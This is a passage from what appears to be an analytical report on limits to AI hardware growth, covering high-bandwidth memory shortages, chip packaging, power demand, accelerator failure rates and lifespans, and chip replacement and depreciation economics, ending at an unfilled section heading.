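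## What else must grow with the processors?

To be useful for AI, a processor needs fast memory to hold the model and the data, a package that joins memory and processor closely, and a building with cooling and electricity. A different industry supplies each of these, with its own factories and waiting times, and the slowest industry limits how many accelerators can come into use.

The slow and fast paths for wafers therefore show only how much the processor factories could produce. Memory, packaging, buildings and power would all have to keep pace.

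### Why AI memory takes so much silicon

Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of 8 or 12 DRAM chips with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through them. The stack sits right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, which entered production in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. Some of the extra silicon goes to the vertical wires and the circuits that drive them. Faults also waste more silicon, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If 98% of layers were sound (a figure for illustration), only 78% of 12-layer stacks would work. Makers also struggle to produce enough HBM4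 chips that run as fast as customers want.

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expects HBM to take nearly 30% of global DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20% (卜, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%*, a Chinese report relaying Reuters). If total capacity stayed the same, ordinary memory would lose an eighth of its wafers. The article suggests that the effect on ordinary memory could be two to three times the change in share, but this seems to be double counting, since the shares already measure wafers.

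The market research firm TrendForce expects total DRAM output, measured in bits, to grow 24% in 2027, according to *2027科技產業大預測／DRAM 供給緊張延續 產品開發傾向高頻寬方案* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Combined with Samsung's shares, this would raise HBM output about 1.6-fold if a bit of HBM comes to need four times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM, or 2-fold if it still needs three times. Both processor paths need 1.8-fold growth that year, so memory would roughly keep pace if the amount of memory per unit of computing stayed the same.

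After 2027, HBM faces the same limit as processors, because its share of wafers can't keep rising forever. If that share stayed at 30% and DRAM capacity kept growing 24% a year, HBM output would rise 1.9-fold by 2030. The slow path needs about 2.3-fold growth, which would take roughly 36% of DRAM wafers. The fast path needs 5.8-fold growth, which would take more than 90%. That isn't realistic, because AI systems also need ordinary memory. In Nvidia's newest racks, each general-purpose processor has three times as much ordinary memory as in the previous generation. Part of the 24% growth also comes from denser memory chips, so DRAM capacity would grow more slowly if the stall in chip improvement spread to memory.

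Designers can equip more accelerators from the same memory supply by putting less memory on each one. TrendForce found that several were considering 8-layer stacks for 2027 instead of the planned 12, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. The same number of memory chips would then serve 50% more accelerators. Each gigabit would cost 10% to 20% more, because the cost of the control chip at the base of every stack would be spread over fewer layers. The change would mainly reduce capacity, since a stack's speed depends mostly on the connections at its base. But large models would have to be split across more accelerators, which would send more data over the slower links between them.

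### What the shortage has done to phones and PCs

In the short run, higher spending on memory has bought almost no extra supply. Global DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price of a bit rose about 4.5-fold.

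Phone buyers are paying part of that cost. The research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $682 in 2027, after price rises of nearly 29% in 2026 and almost 17% in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*. IDC forecasts shipments of 953 million phones in 2027, the lowest since 2012. Shipments of phones under $200 would fall most, from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million. IDC says that AI orders and long-term contracts already account for around half of memory production capacity, and that some cloud companies have secured supplies until 2030 or 2031.

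Fewer phones and PCs would free some memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release ordinary memory with bits equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. But HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet 20% to 27% of that demand. A 10% fall, the low end of the decline they expected, would yield enough for about 8% to 11%.

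Memory makers have also had less reason to switch wafers to HBM. HBM used to earn higher margins than ordinary DRAM, but a steep rise in ordinary DRAM prices in early 2026 erased that advantage. Chiam and colleagues predicted that AI customers would have to pay more for additional HBM, and that the 2027 contracts would reflect this. TrendForce now expects the average HBM price to rise 121% that year, partly because buyers are moving to more expensive generations.

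Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage chips will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow 50% in 2027, so the money left for everything else would shrink by about 9%.

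That forecast looks too extreme. It implies that the cloud companies' spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while another research firm, DIGITIMES, expects the whole memory industry's revenue to grow only 34%. Both forecasts could be right only if other buyers cut their spending very sharply. Even with a much smaller shift, part of any increase in AI budgets would go to higher memory prices and add no computing power.

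### How long the memory shortage could last

SK Hynix, the main supplier of HBM, expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August that supply and demand should be more balanced after that (Asianet Newsable, *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*). The company repeated the warning in October, by which time it had signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Ganglani also reports that the company will spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025.

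Memory plants take about as long to build as processor fabs. SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which will stack and test memory chips made in South Korea. It plans to open the cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and start volume production in the third quarter of 2029, three years after breaking ground, according to 聯合新聞網's *記憶體缺貨到2030年！SK海力士擴產不怕變過剩 揭「這次不一樣」*. Two smaller Taiwanese makers of ordinary DRAM are on similar schedules. Nanya plans to process 30,000 wafers a month at a new fab in 2028, and Winbond plans to start an expansion in January 2027 and reach volume production at the end of 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *三星示警…DRAM明年更吃緊 有助南亞科、華邦接單量能*.

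Money alone has not shortened these times. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI forecast that HBM would remain the bottleneck through 2027.

Other forecasts put the end of the shortage earlier. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance of supply matching demand before late 2028, as Herbst (2026) reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. TrendForce expects prices of ordinary DRAM to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*.

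Micron's chief executive, by contrast, said in September that the memory market would be clearly tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026. *Trendforce*, an article on the dispute by the Swiss retailer Digitec, points out that TrendForce is forecasting prices of ordinary DRAM, while the makers are talking about all memory, including HBM. TrendForce also used later signals, from the final quarter of 2026. The makers gain bargaining power when customers fear a shortage. But falling prices in early 2028 are hard to reconcile with Micron's view of that year, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably wrong.

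### Packaging: the bottleneck that eased

Finished memory stacks and processors still have to be joined into one unit. In TSMC's main process for this, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries very dense, short wiring between them. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections for a modern accelerator.

Epoch AI estimated that four companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, a figure that has been widely quoted. It estimated supply and demand separately. For demand, it took its estimates of chip sales, adjusted Nvidia's and AMD's for inventories, and multiplied by the packaging and memory each kind of chip needs. It shifted the supply figures by about eight weeks because packaging happens well before a chip ships.

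The supply figures are less certain, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI took estimates from the website SemiWiki and from TrendForce, and measured HBM by value, using Micron's statements about the size of the market. Its May 2026 explorer gives a lower share for packaging, with the four designers taking nearly all CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025 but about 80% to 85% once TSMC had expanded. The HBM estimate was closer to the later data, which show the same companies using nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025.

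TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity much faster than its processor wafer capacity. According to the estimates behind Epoch AI's analysis, CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. DIGITIMES expects 220,000 at the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*. Capacity would then grow about 77% a year from 2025, close to TSMC's plan for more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, reported in TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

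Packaging capacity could probably grow even faster if there were more processors to package. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC sizes its CoWoS capacity to match its supply of N3 wafers, because spare packaging lines would be useless. Other companies can do some of the packaging. Amkor has packaged Nvidia chips, and Google and Amazon are using a rival process from Intel to differing degrees.

Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now makes them up to 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, with a yield of 98%. It plans packages of 14 times that area, with 20 HBM stacks, for 2028. Larger packages connect more silicon at high speed, which would be especially useful if chips stopped improving.

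### Buildings and grid connections

Accelerators can sit unused after they leave the factory because no data centre is ready for them, which is why several million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running. Chiam and colleagues write that power and data centres were the earlier constraints, but that by March 2026 a shortage of chips had become a bigger one. Ganglani reported that by October, fears about bottlenecks in data-centre construction and about returns on AI spending had helped to push SK Hynix's shares down by just over half from their peak.

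Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that a data centre can be running within two to three years, while new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. It also found that waiting times had doubled in three years for cables and for transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site.

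Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but few companies make large ones. The largest, GE Vernova, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. That is roughly four years of output at 20 GW a year, the rate it was expanding towards. Turbine makers, like chipmakers, need years to add capacity and remember earlier booms that ended badly.

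Power is harder to supply for a single giant training run, because one developer needs all of it at the same time. At the power use implied by Epoch AI's estimates, the run of 20 million H100e discussed above would need about 11 to 13 GW. In 2025 Meta announced a site in Ohio of about 1 GW as one of its largest projects. The developer would have to link more than ten sites of that size or wait for much larger ones.

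### Electricity when chips stop saving it

The power that AI hardware needs is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation, plus cooling and other overheads. New chips have usually used less energy per operation, so power has grown more slowly than compute. Suppose compute grows 1.8-fold each year. If the energy per operation falls by a quarter each year, power grows 1.35-fold a year, or 3.3-fold in four years. If the energy per operation stays constant, power grows as fast as compute, or 10.5-fold in four years.

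Energy efficiency could keep improving even if price-performance stalled, because a new chip could cost more per FLOP/s and still use less electricity. But the two have tended to improve together, since smaller transistors and better designs help both, so a general stall in chip progress would probably affect both.

The first 15 million H100e needed more than 10 GW, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's data. At the same efficiency, 150 million H100e would need more than 100 GW. Total sales would pass 150 million around the end of 2028 on both processor paths, if factories could also supply the memory.

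The table shows how much power each year's new chips would need. The lower figures assume 1.8 million H100e per gigawatt, the highest value consistent with Patel's numbers for Nvidia's Rubin systems. The higher figures assume 1.5 million, the average of Epoch AI's estimate.

| Year | New H100e, slow path | New power, slow path | New H100e, fast path | New power, fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 million | 14–17 GW | 25 million | 14–17 GW |
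| 2027 | 45 million | 25–30 GW | 45 million | 25–30 GW |
| 2028 | 65 million | 36–43 GW | 80 million | 44–53 GW |
| 2029 | 80 million | 44–53 GW | 145 million | 81–97 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | 56–67 GW | 260 million | 144–173 GW |

The slow path adds about 180 to 210 GW of power demand over the five years, and the fast path adds 310 to 370 GW. Owners could meet part of this demand by retiring old chips and using their power for new ones, but that saves little when the new chips are no more efficient.

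Even if the new chips on the slow path drew only 60% of their full power on average, they would use 110 to 130 GW. That is at least as much as the IEA expected all the world's data centres to use in 2030, including those that do no AI work. In April 2025 it projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 108 GW, up from about 47 GW in 2024.

The world could generate that much electricity. The IEA forecast in October 2025 that countries would add about 4,600 GW of renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030, most of it solar. Solar and wind plants produce well below their rated power on average. Assuming a round 20%, the additions would supply about 900 GW, and the slow path would use between a fifth and a quarter of that.

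Getting a steady supply of electricity to particular places on time is harder. Much of the new solar capacity is in countries where AI companies build few data centres, and chips that run day and night also need storage or gas plants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) names energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

### Which limit comes first

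Memory looks like the tightest limit in 2027 and probably into 2028. The HBM makers have sold nearly all their output, and the new plants with announced dates will add little before 2028 or 2029. The supply of N3 wafers is almost as tight. If memory makers shifted wafers to HBM faster than Samsung expects, processors would quickly become the limit again. Packaging is the least worrying manufacturing step, since TSMC can expand it alongside its wafer production and other companies can help.

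Power and grid connections will probably become the main limit between 2028 and 2030 if chips stop becoming more efficient. On the slow path, the power needed for each year's new chips grows about fourfold between 2026 and 2030, and most of the power plants and lines for 2030 must be ordered by about 2027. With normal gains in efficiency, memory or wafers could remain the limit for longer. The fast path seems infeasible either way, because it would need nearly all the world's DRAM wafers by 2030.

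Forecasts differ mainly for 2028. SK Hynix and Micron expect memory to stay scarce, while TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM to become cheaper, partly because it expects customers to build fewer data centres. Its reasons include power shortages, a more cautious US policy on data centres after the November elections, and the chance that Nvidia will lend less to neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Lower memory prices in 2028 could therefore mean that power or money has become the limit on computing.

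## How long do AI chips keep working?

Keeping an existing accelerator running for another year takes only the electricity and space it already uses, while a new one needs wafers, memory and a power supply that other buyers also want. An accelerator's physical life, the time until it fails permanently, limits how long it can run. Owners often switch chips off earlier because newer ones are cheaper to run, but that reason is weaker in the flat-price scenario.

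### How an accelerator fails

An accelerator consists of a processor, stacks of memory, a circuit board, power-supply parts and connectors, and a failure in any of them can stop it from working.

Memory errors are the best-documented faults. A memory cell stores a bit as a tiny electric charge, which heat, radiation or a defect can disturb. Error-correcting codes can repair one wrong bit in a group, but can only detect two. When the codes can't repair an error on Nvidia's A100 or H100, the driver tries to stop the program that used the bad data, and the chip replaces the faulty row of memory with one of 512 spare rows at the next reset. Once the spares run out, the chip can't replace any more faulty rows.

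Temperature changes wear out solder joints and connectors. Silicon, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts, so repeated heating and cooling strains the joints until one cracks. A common engineering rule is that the number of cycles a joint survives falls with roughly the square of the temperature swing, so halving the swing gives about four times as many cycles.

Transistors and wiring also age. Strong electric fields gradually trap charge in a transistor's insulating layer, which makes it switch more slowly. In the wires, current pushes metal atoms along until a gap opens, a process called electromigration. Engineers estimate the median life of a wire with Black's equation:

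median life = A × J^(−n) × exp(E / kT)

J is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and E the energy barrier that atoms must overcome to move. A and n are constants fitted to test data, with n usually between 1 and 2. For example, if E is 0.8 electronvolts, a plausible value, a wire at 75 °C lasts about twice as long as one at 85 °C.

Some damaged circuits keep running and give wrong answers without warning. Error-checking codes protect the data in an accelerator's memory and caches, but its arithmetic circuits often have no equivalent check. In a training run, where thousands of chips combine their results, one chip's errors can spread to all of them. Operators look for such chips by running calculations whose answers they already know. A chip that fails these tests counts as lost even though it still runs, and studies based on error logs will not count it.

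### Errors that a restart clears

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed 448 A100s there for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, but the operators replaced only four of the chips, all because they would no longer start. The H100s had 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two chips because of memory faults.

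About 60% of the A100 errors came from the unit that manages memory addresses, which also reports an error when a user's program tries to use an address that doesn't exist. Another quarter came from a small control processor on the GPU, and a restart usually clears those. But one uncorrectable memory error on an H100 put the server out of use for 19 hours before it accepted jobs again. Overall, the servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time.

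The replacements equal about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year. Because the counts are so small, the true rates could be considerably higher or lower. The 95% range for the H100s is 0.1% to 3% a year.

These rates leave out the testing period before Delta opened, when critical errors came about ten times as often. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that a single GPU caused 99% of one type of memory error. Operators can find such chips with early stress tests and replace them. Failure rates typically start high, fall to a low plateau and rise again as parts wear out. Delta's A100s had reached the plateau, and their error rate showed no clear trend over the 895 days. The study ended before any wear-out phase, so it offers little evidence about lifetimes beyond five years.

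Newer chips may be more prone to memory errors. Uncorrectable memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often per GPU on the H100s as on the A100s, mostly because each H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. Cui and colleagues also suspect the H100's lower signalling voltage and its larger number of memory stacks, which makes the memory harder to cool. Nvidia kept the number of spare rows at 512 despite the larger memory, and eight attempts to replace a faulty row failed on the H100s, compared with none on the A100s.

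Larger clusters have more frequent interruptions. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to CUDO Compute's *Why identical GPU clusters diverge in production*. Epoch AI counts 268 of these as GPU-related, which is one for every nine years of GPU operation, or 11% of the GPUs a year. The share that Meta lost permanently must have been smaller, because some of these GPUs would have worked again after a restart or repair. The run was also too short to measure wear after five years.

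Temporary faults can take more hardware out of use than permanent ones. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s at once. Keeping it running 99.9% of the time would require about 5% more GPUs as spares if each repair took 2.2 hours, or 2% if each took five minutes.

### Chips older than five years

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework during that time, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. Its analysis of more than 100,000 GPU-years shows that reliability depended on how well the machine carried heat away.

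*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min et al., 2023) uses records for more than 30,000 GPUs on Titan. Since the machine held 18,688 at a time, ORNL must have installed more than 11,000 replacements, or roughly 11 for every 100 GPU-years. That is probably well above the natural failure rate, because the rework may have removed many GPUs that still worked. Titan shows that a large GPU system can run for almost seven years, but that one weak part can force the owner to replace much of it.

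The evidence is thinner for the newer chips that cloud companies use. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server, according to WhiteFiber, which sells AI computing and benefits if customers trust older chips. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of these servers were under six years old. AWS may have replaced individual GPUs inside them, but Garman's statement suggests that A100s in commercial use have not failed en masse by their fifth year.

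Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that mentions of the A100 in research papers will stay flat this year at about 15,300, while those of the V100, which dates from 2017, will fall 34%. Epoch AI's data show almost no growth in total V100 computing power after early 2021, so most V100s still in use are probably more than five years old. The mentions show that some chips last that long, but not what fraction do, since researchers may stop using a working chip because they have a better one.

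### Does heavy use wear chips out in one to three years?

A much shorter estimate has circulated widely in the debate about AI spending. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, put the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, citing wear and obsolescence. His evidence for wear comes from one unnamed Google architect, who said that GPUs running at 60% to 70% utilisation survive one or two years, or three at most, because of thermal and electrical stress. He also argued that older chips become obsolete because Nvidia's newer ones run AI models four to five times faster, but this affects how long a chip is worth running, not how long it works. He invited corrections to his analysis.

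The field data don't fit the architect's figures. If GPUs lasted three years on average and failed at a steady rate, Meta would have lost about 800 in its 54-day run, three times the number of interruptions from all GPU-related causes. Delta's operators would have replaced more than 350 A100s, but they replaced four.

Chips could run well for two years and then fail together, rather than failing at a steady rate, and the Llama 3 run was too short to rule that out. Delta's A100s ran for almost two and a half years without a rising error rate, but under gentler conditions than many commercial chips. Liquid cooling kept them at 40 °C on average, and their utilisation was 51%. AWS's A100s are better evidence on commercial use. WhiteFiber attributes their long service to demand exceeding supply, which suggests that AWS has kept them busy. Heavy use may well shorten lives, particularly with poor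 cooling, but one to three years is not a credible estimate of the typical physical life of a data-centre GPU.

### How many chips would survive

Epoch AI subtracts failed chips when it estimates the total computing power of Nvidia GPUs. It assumes that chip lifespans are normally distributed, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean lies between the failure rates on Titan (one per 2.9 GPU-years) and in Meta's run (one per nine GPU-years). The standard deviation comes from the research group AI Impacts.

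After subtracting failures, Epoch AI put the total installed Nvidia computing power at about 4×10^21 FLOP/s in early 2025, growing 2.3-fold a year. At that growth rate, its failure model implies that about 3% of the Nvidia computing power ever installed had been lost. The loss is small because most of the computing power was new. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provided 77% of it. With a mean life of three years, the loss would be about 16%. Epoch AI found the same growth rate whether it assumed a mean life of three, five or nine years.

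The model probably underestimates how long chips last. Its two inputs measure the time between failures, many of which a restart or repair would have fixed, and Epoch AI treats them as lower bounds on lifespan. For Delta's 448 A100s, the model predicts about 20 permanent failures in the first 895 days, five times the number of chips that the operators replaced.

A simpler approach assumes that the same fraction of the remaining chips fails each year. If 5% fail permanently each year, 0.95^5, or 77%, still work after five years. If 9% fail each year, 0.91^5, or 62%, still work. The table compares these figures with rates from the field and with Epoch AI's model.

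| Assumption | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% lost a year (A100 replacements on Delta) | 98% | 96% |
| 5% lost a year | 77% | 60% |
| 9% lost a year | 62% | 39% |
| 11% lost a year (every GPU-related interruption in Meta's run counted as a dead chip) | 56% | 31% |
| Epoch AI's model (mean 5 years, standard deviation 1.5) | 50% | under 0.1% |

The Delta row can't be right over ten years because it assumes that chips never wear out. The 11% row overstates losses among young chips, but it is close to Titan's replacement rate with all the rework included. For the first five years, losses of 1% to 5% a year fit the evidence best. Beyond five years, nobody has published good survival data on modern accelerators, so the difference between 60% and 39% surviving at ten years depends on guesses about wear-out.

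### What would make chips last longer

Running chips at lower clock speeds is probably the cheapest way to extend their lives. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. Cutting the frequency by 20% and the voltage by 10% would reduce this power by about 35% and the average current in the wires by 28%. In Black's equation with n = 2, the lower current nearly doubles the wires' median life, before counting any benefit from lower temperatures. A slower clock also gives aged transistors more time to switch, so a chip that makes errors at full speed may still compute correctly at a lower one. The owner gets less computing each year in exchange for more years of use, but the loss is smaller for jobs that mostly wait for memory.

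Steadier temperatures would protect the solder joints. Liquid cooling helps, and so does scheduling that keeps chips from repeatedly switching between full load and idle. The Titan findings support better cooling, and ORNL's lessons from them include collecting detailed data to give operators early warning of faults. Operators could then move work off a failing GPU before it ruins a long job.

Spare parts matter most once a generation is out of production. A failed fan, power supply or network card can stop an accelerator server, leaving its working GPUs idle until the part is replaced. Owners can take parts from dead servers or buy spares while they are still being made, but they also need the manufacturer to keep updating the driver software.

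Manufacturers could do more to design chips that last longer. More spare memory rows would let a chip keep working after more faults, but would reduce its usable memory. Parts that fail early, such as power components, could sit on boards that a technician can swap without discarding the processor. Recent designs have moved towards tighter integration, which leaves fewer connections to fail. On Delta, the H100s share a module with a general-purpose processor, and they had none of the lost connections that the A100s had, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to that packaging. But if one part of such a module fails, the owner may have to replace the whole module. Memory stacks are the hardest part to replace because they are packaged so closely with the processor that swapping one is rarely practical.

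## When is an old chip worth keeping?

Few accelerators seem to wear out in their first five years, so when owners retire them that early, it is mostly because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity and floor space. If chips stopped improving, owners would therefore keep their existing ones longer.

### The replacement rule

An old chip is worth keeping if its output earns more than its power, space and upkeep cost. What's left after those costs must also exceed what a new chip would earn in the same power slot, after subtracting the new chip's running costs and purchase price. The old chip's purchase price doesn't matter, because switching it off won't bring the money back.

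For an old and a new chip that would use the same power, the rule is:

keep the old chip while E_old − R_old > 0 and E_old − R_old > E_new − R_new − C_new

If a new chip does no more work per watt than the old one, both earn the same, but the new chip also has to cover the yearly cost of owning it. The old chip is therefore worth keeping until it breaks, or until its yearly upkeep exceeds the new chip's by more than that cost.

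When chips improve, the old chip's earnings fall, because competitors with newer chips sell the same computing for less. If the price of computing falls by a fraction d each year, the old chip stops covering its running costs after T years:

T = ln(E_old / R_old) / −ln(1 − d)

A chip that earns four times its running costs would cover them for another 4.4 years if prices fell 27% a year. If prices stayed flat, its earnings would never fall below those costs.

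The comparison with a new chip matters most where power is short. If there is enough power for every chip, competition pushes the profit on a new one towards zero, and an old chip is worth keeping as long as it covers its running costs. An owner with no spare power has to remove an old chip to install a new one, so the choice depends on how much work each does per watt. Even if price-performance stalled, a new chip that cost the same per FLOP/s but used half the power could therefore still displace old ones in a full data centre.

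### What a year of ownership costs

Suppose a chip costs P at the start of the year. The owner borrows that sum at interest rate r, or gives up the same return on their own money. During the year a fraction f of such chips fails. By the end of it, new chips with the same computing power cost a fraction d less, so nobody will pay more than P(1 − d) for a surviving old one. The cost of owning the chip for the year is what the owner put in, with interest, minus the expected value left at the end:

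P(1 + r) − P(1 − f)(1 − d) = P(r + f + d − fd)

The last term is small, and dropping it leaves a simple approximation:

yearly cost of owning a chip ≈ price × (interest + failure rate + yearly fall in price)

If interest is 10%, 7% of chips fail each year and chip prices fall 27% a year, owning a chip for a year costs 44% of its purchase price, or $13,200 for a $30,000 chip. If prices stay flat, it costs 17%, or $5,100.

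All three inputs are rough assumptions. The 27% yearly fall lies between two rates implied by Epoch AI's figures, 23% from comparing the A100 with the GB300 and 33% from the average for 2023 to 2025. The 7% is higher than the field evidence supports for young chips, but it leaves some room for wear later on. The 10% interest rate is higher than the borrowing costs of CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave (2026) reported net interest of $846 million for the third quarter of 2026. Its debt was about $46.9 billion, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026), so it was paying roughly 7% a year. Shareholders want a higher return than lenders, so 10% is reasonable for the two together.

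The drop from 0.44 to 0.17 partly compensates buyers for a stall, but only for about three years. If prices had kept falling 27% a year, a buyer three years later would have paid 39% of the original price, and 0.44 of that is 0.17 of the original price. After that, a year of computing would cost more than it would have without the stall. This assumes that sellers don't raise prices when they see that chips hold their value.

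### A saving that comes only once

A longer life also spreads the purchase price over more years. If a buyer repays the price in equal yearly payments at interest rate r over n years, each payment is:

payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 10% interest, the yearly payment on a chip is 26.4% of its price over five years and 16.3% over ten, which is 38% lower. Doubling the life doesn't halve the payment, because the owner pays interest for longer. Failures reduce the saving further. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the full cost is spread over those still working, the longer life lowers the cost per working chip by 32%.

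Delivered cost per FLOP is everything an owner spends on a chip divided by the operations the chip performs. It falls by a smaller percentage than the payments for the chip do, because a longer life doesn't make power or space cheaper. If those payments were, for illustration, 70% of the total, a 38% cut in them would lower the total by 27%.

Keeping chips for ten years instead of five lowers the cost only once, whereas better chips used to lower it every year. The 38% cut in annual payments buys 1.6 times as much computing per dollar, a gain that took about 15 months when price-performance grew 49% a year. Moving from ten years to twenty would cut payments by another 28%, if the chips survived that long. However long the chips last, annual payments can't fall below 10% of the price, because the interest alone costs that much.

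### How long companies say their chips last

Company accounts don't show this yearly cost of ownership. Companies depreciate the chip, which means they spread its purchase price over an estimated useful life, usually in equal yearly charges. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. The yearly charge is $10,000 over a four-year life and $5,000 over eight years. The longer estimate raises reported profit in the first four years, even though the chip and its price are the same.

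*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies commonly depreciated servers over three or four years and now use five or six. Amazon went from five years to six in 2024, then returned to five for some of its equipment in January 2025. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual report attribute the return to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $889 million of depreciation in the first nine months of 2025, according to a company filing quoted in *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025). In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years.

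Microsoft raised the expected life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25, as ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reported in October 2026. The change covers only the buildings and does not affect the schedule for chips.

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argues that these schedules are far too long. He says Nvidia brings out new chips so quickly that a chip's real economic life is two to three years. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or about $59 billion a year. 李, in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, put the combined yearly depreciation of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion in June 2026, almost double the level of two years earlier.

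Kshirsagar, who makes a similar estimate, is mainly concerned about competition. In his example, Microsoft spends about $40 billion of its annual AI budget on computing hardware. Replacing that hardware every three years would cost about $13 billion a year, but depreciating it over six years halves the reported expense. He argues that low reported costs let the largest companies sell AI services cheaply for three to six years and lock in customers before the real costs appear. He also contrasts AI chips with the optical fibre left over from the 2001 telecom bust. Buyers of bankrupt networks could use that fibre for decades, but he expects three-year-old chips to be of little use to newcomers. This contrast depends on chips continuing to improve, and second-hand chips would be a much better bargain if they stopped improving.

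Bitcoin mining is the strongest precedent for the critics. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months because more power-efficient models kept arriving, though miners depreciated them over five years. Electricity is a large part of a miner's costs, and miners compete for a limited supply of new coins, so each more efficient machine pushes older ones closer to losing money. In the formula for T, these machines had a high d and a low ratio of earnings to running costs. That ratio has been much higher for AI chips.

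How a depreciation schedule spreads the loss of value matters as well as its length. A chip that loses 27% of its value each year has 39% left after three years, but a six-year schedule with equal instalments still values it at 50%. Accounts on that schedule would overstate the chip's value in its early years, even if it stayed in use for all six. A company that buys far more chips every year always has a young fleet, so its accounts could be too optimistic for as long as that growth lasts. If prices stayed flat, a six-year schedule would instead write chips off faster than they lost value.

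### The replies to Burry and Kshirsagar

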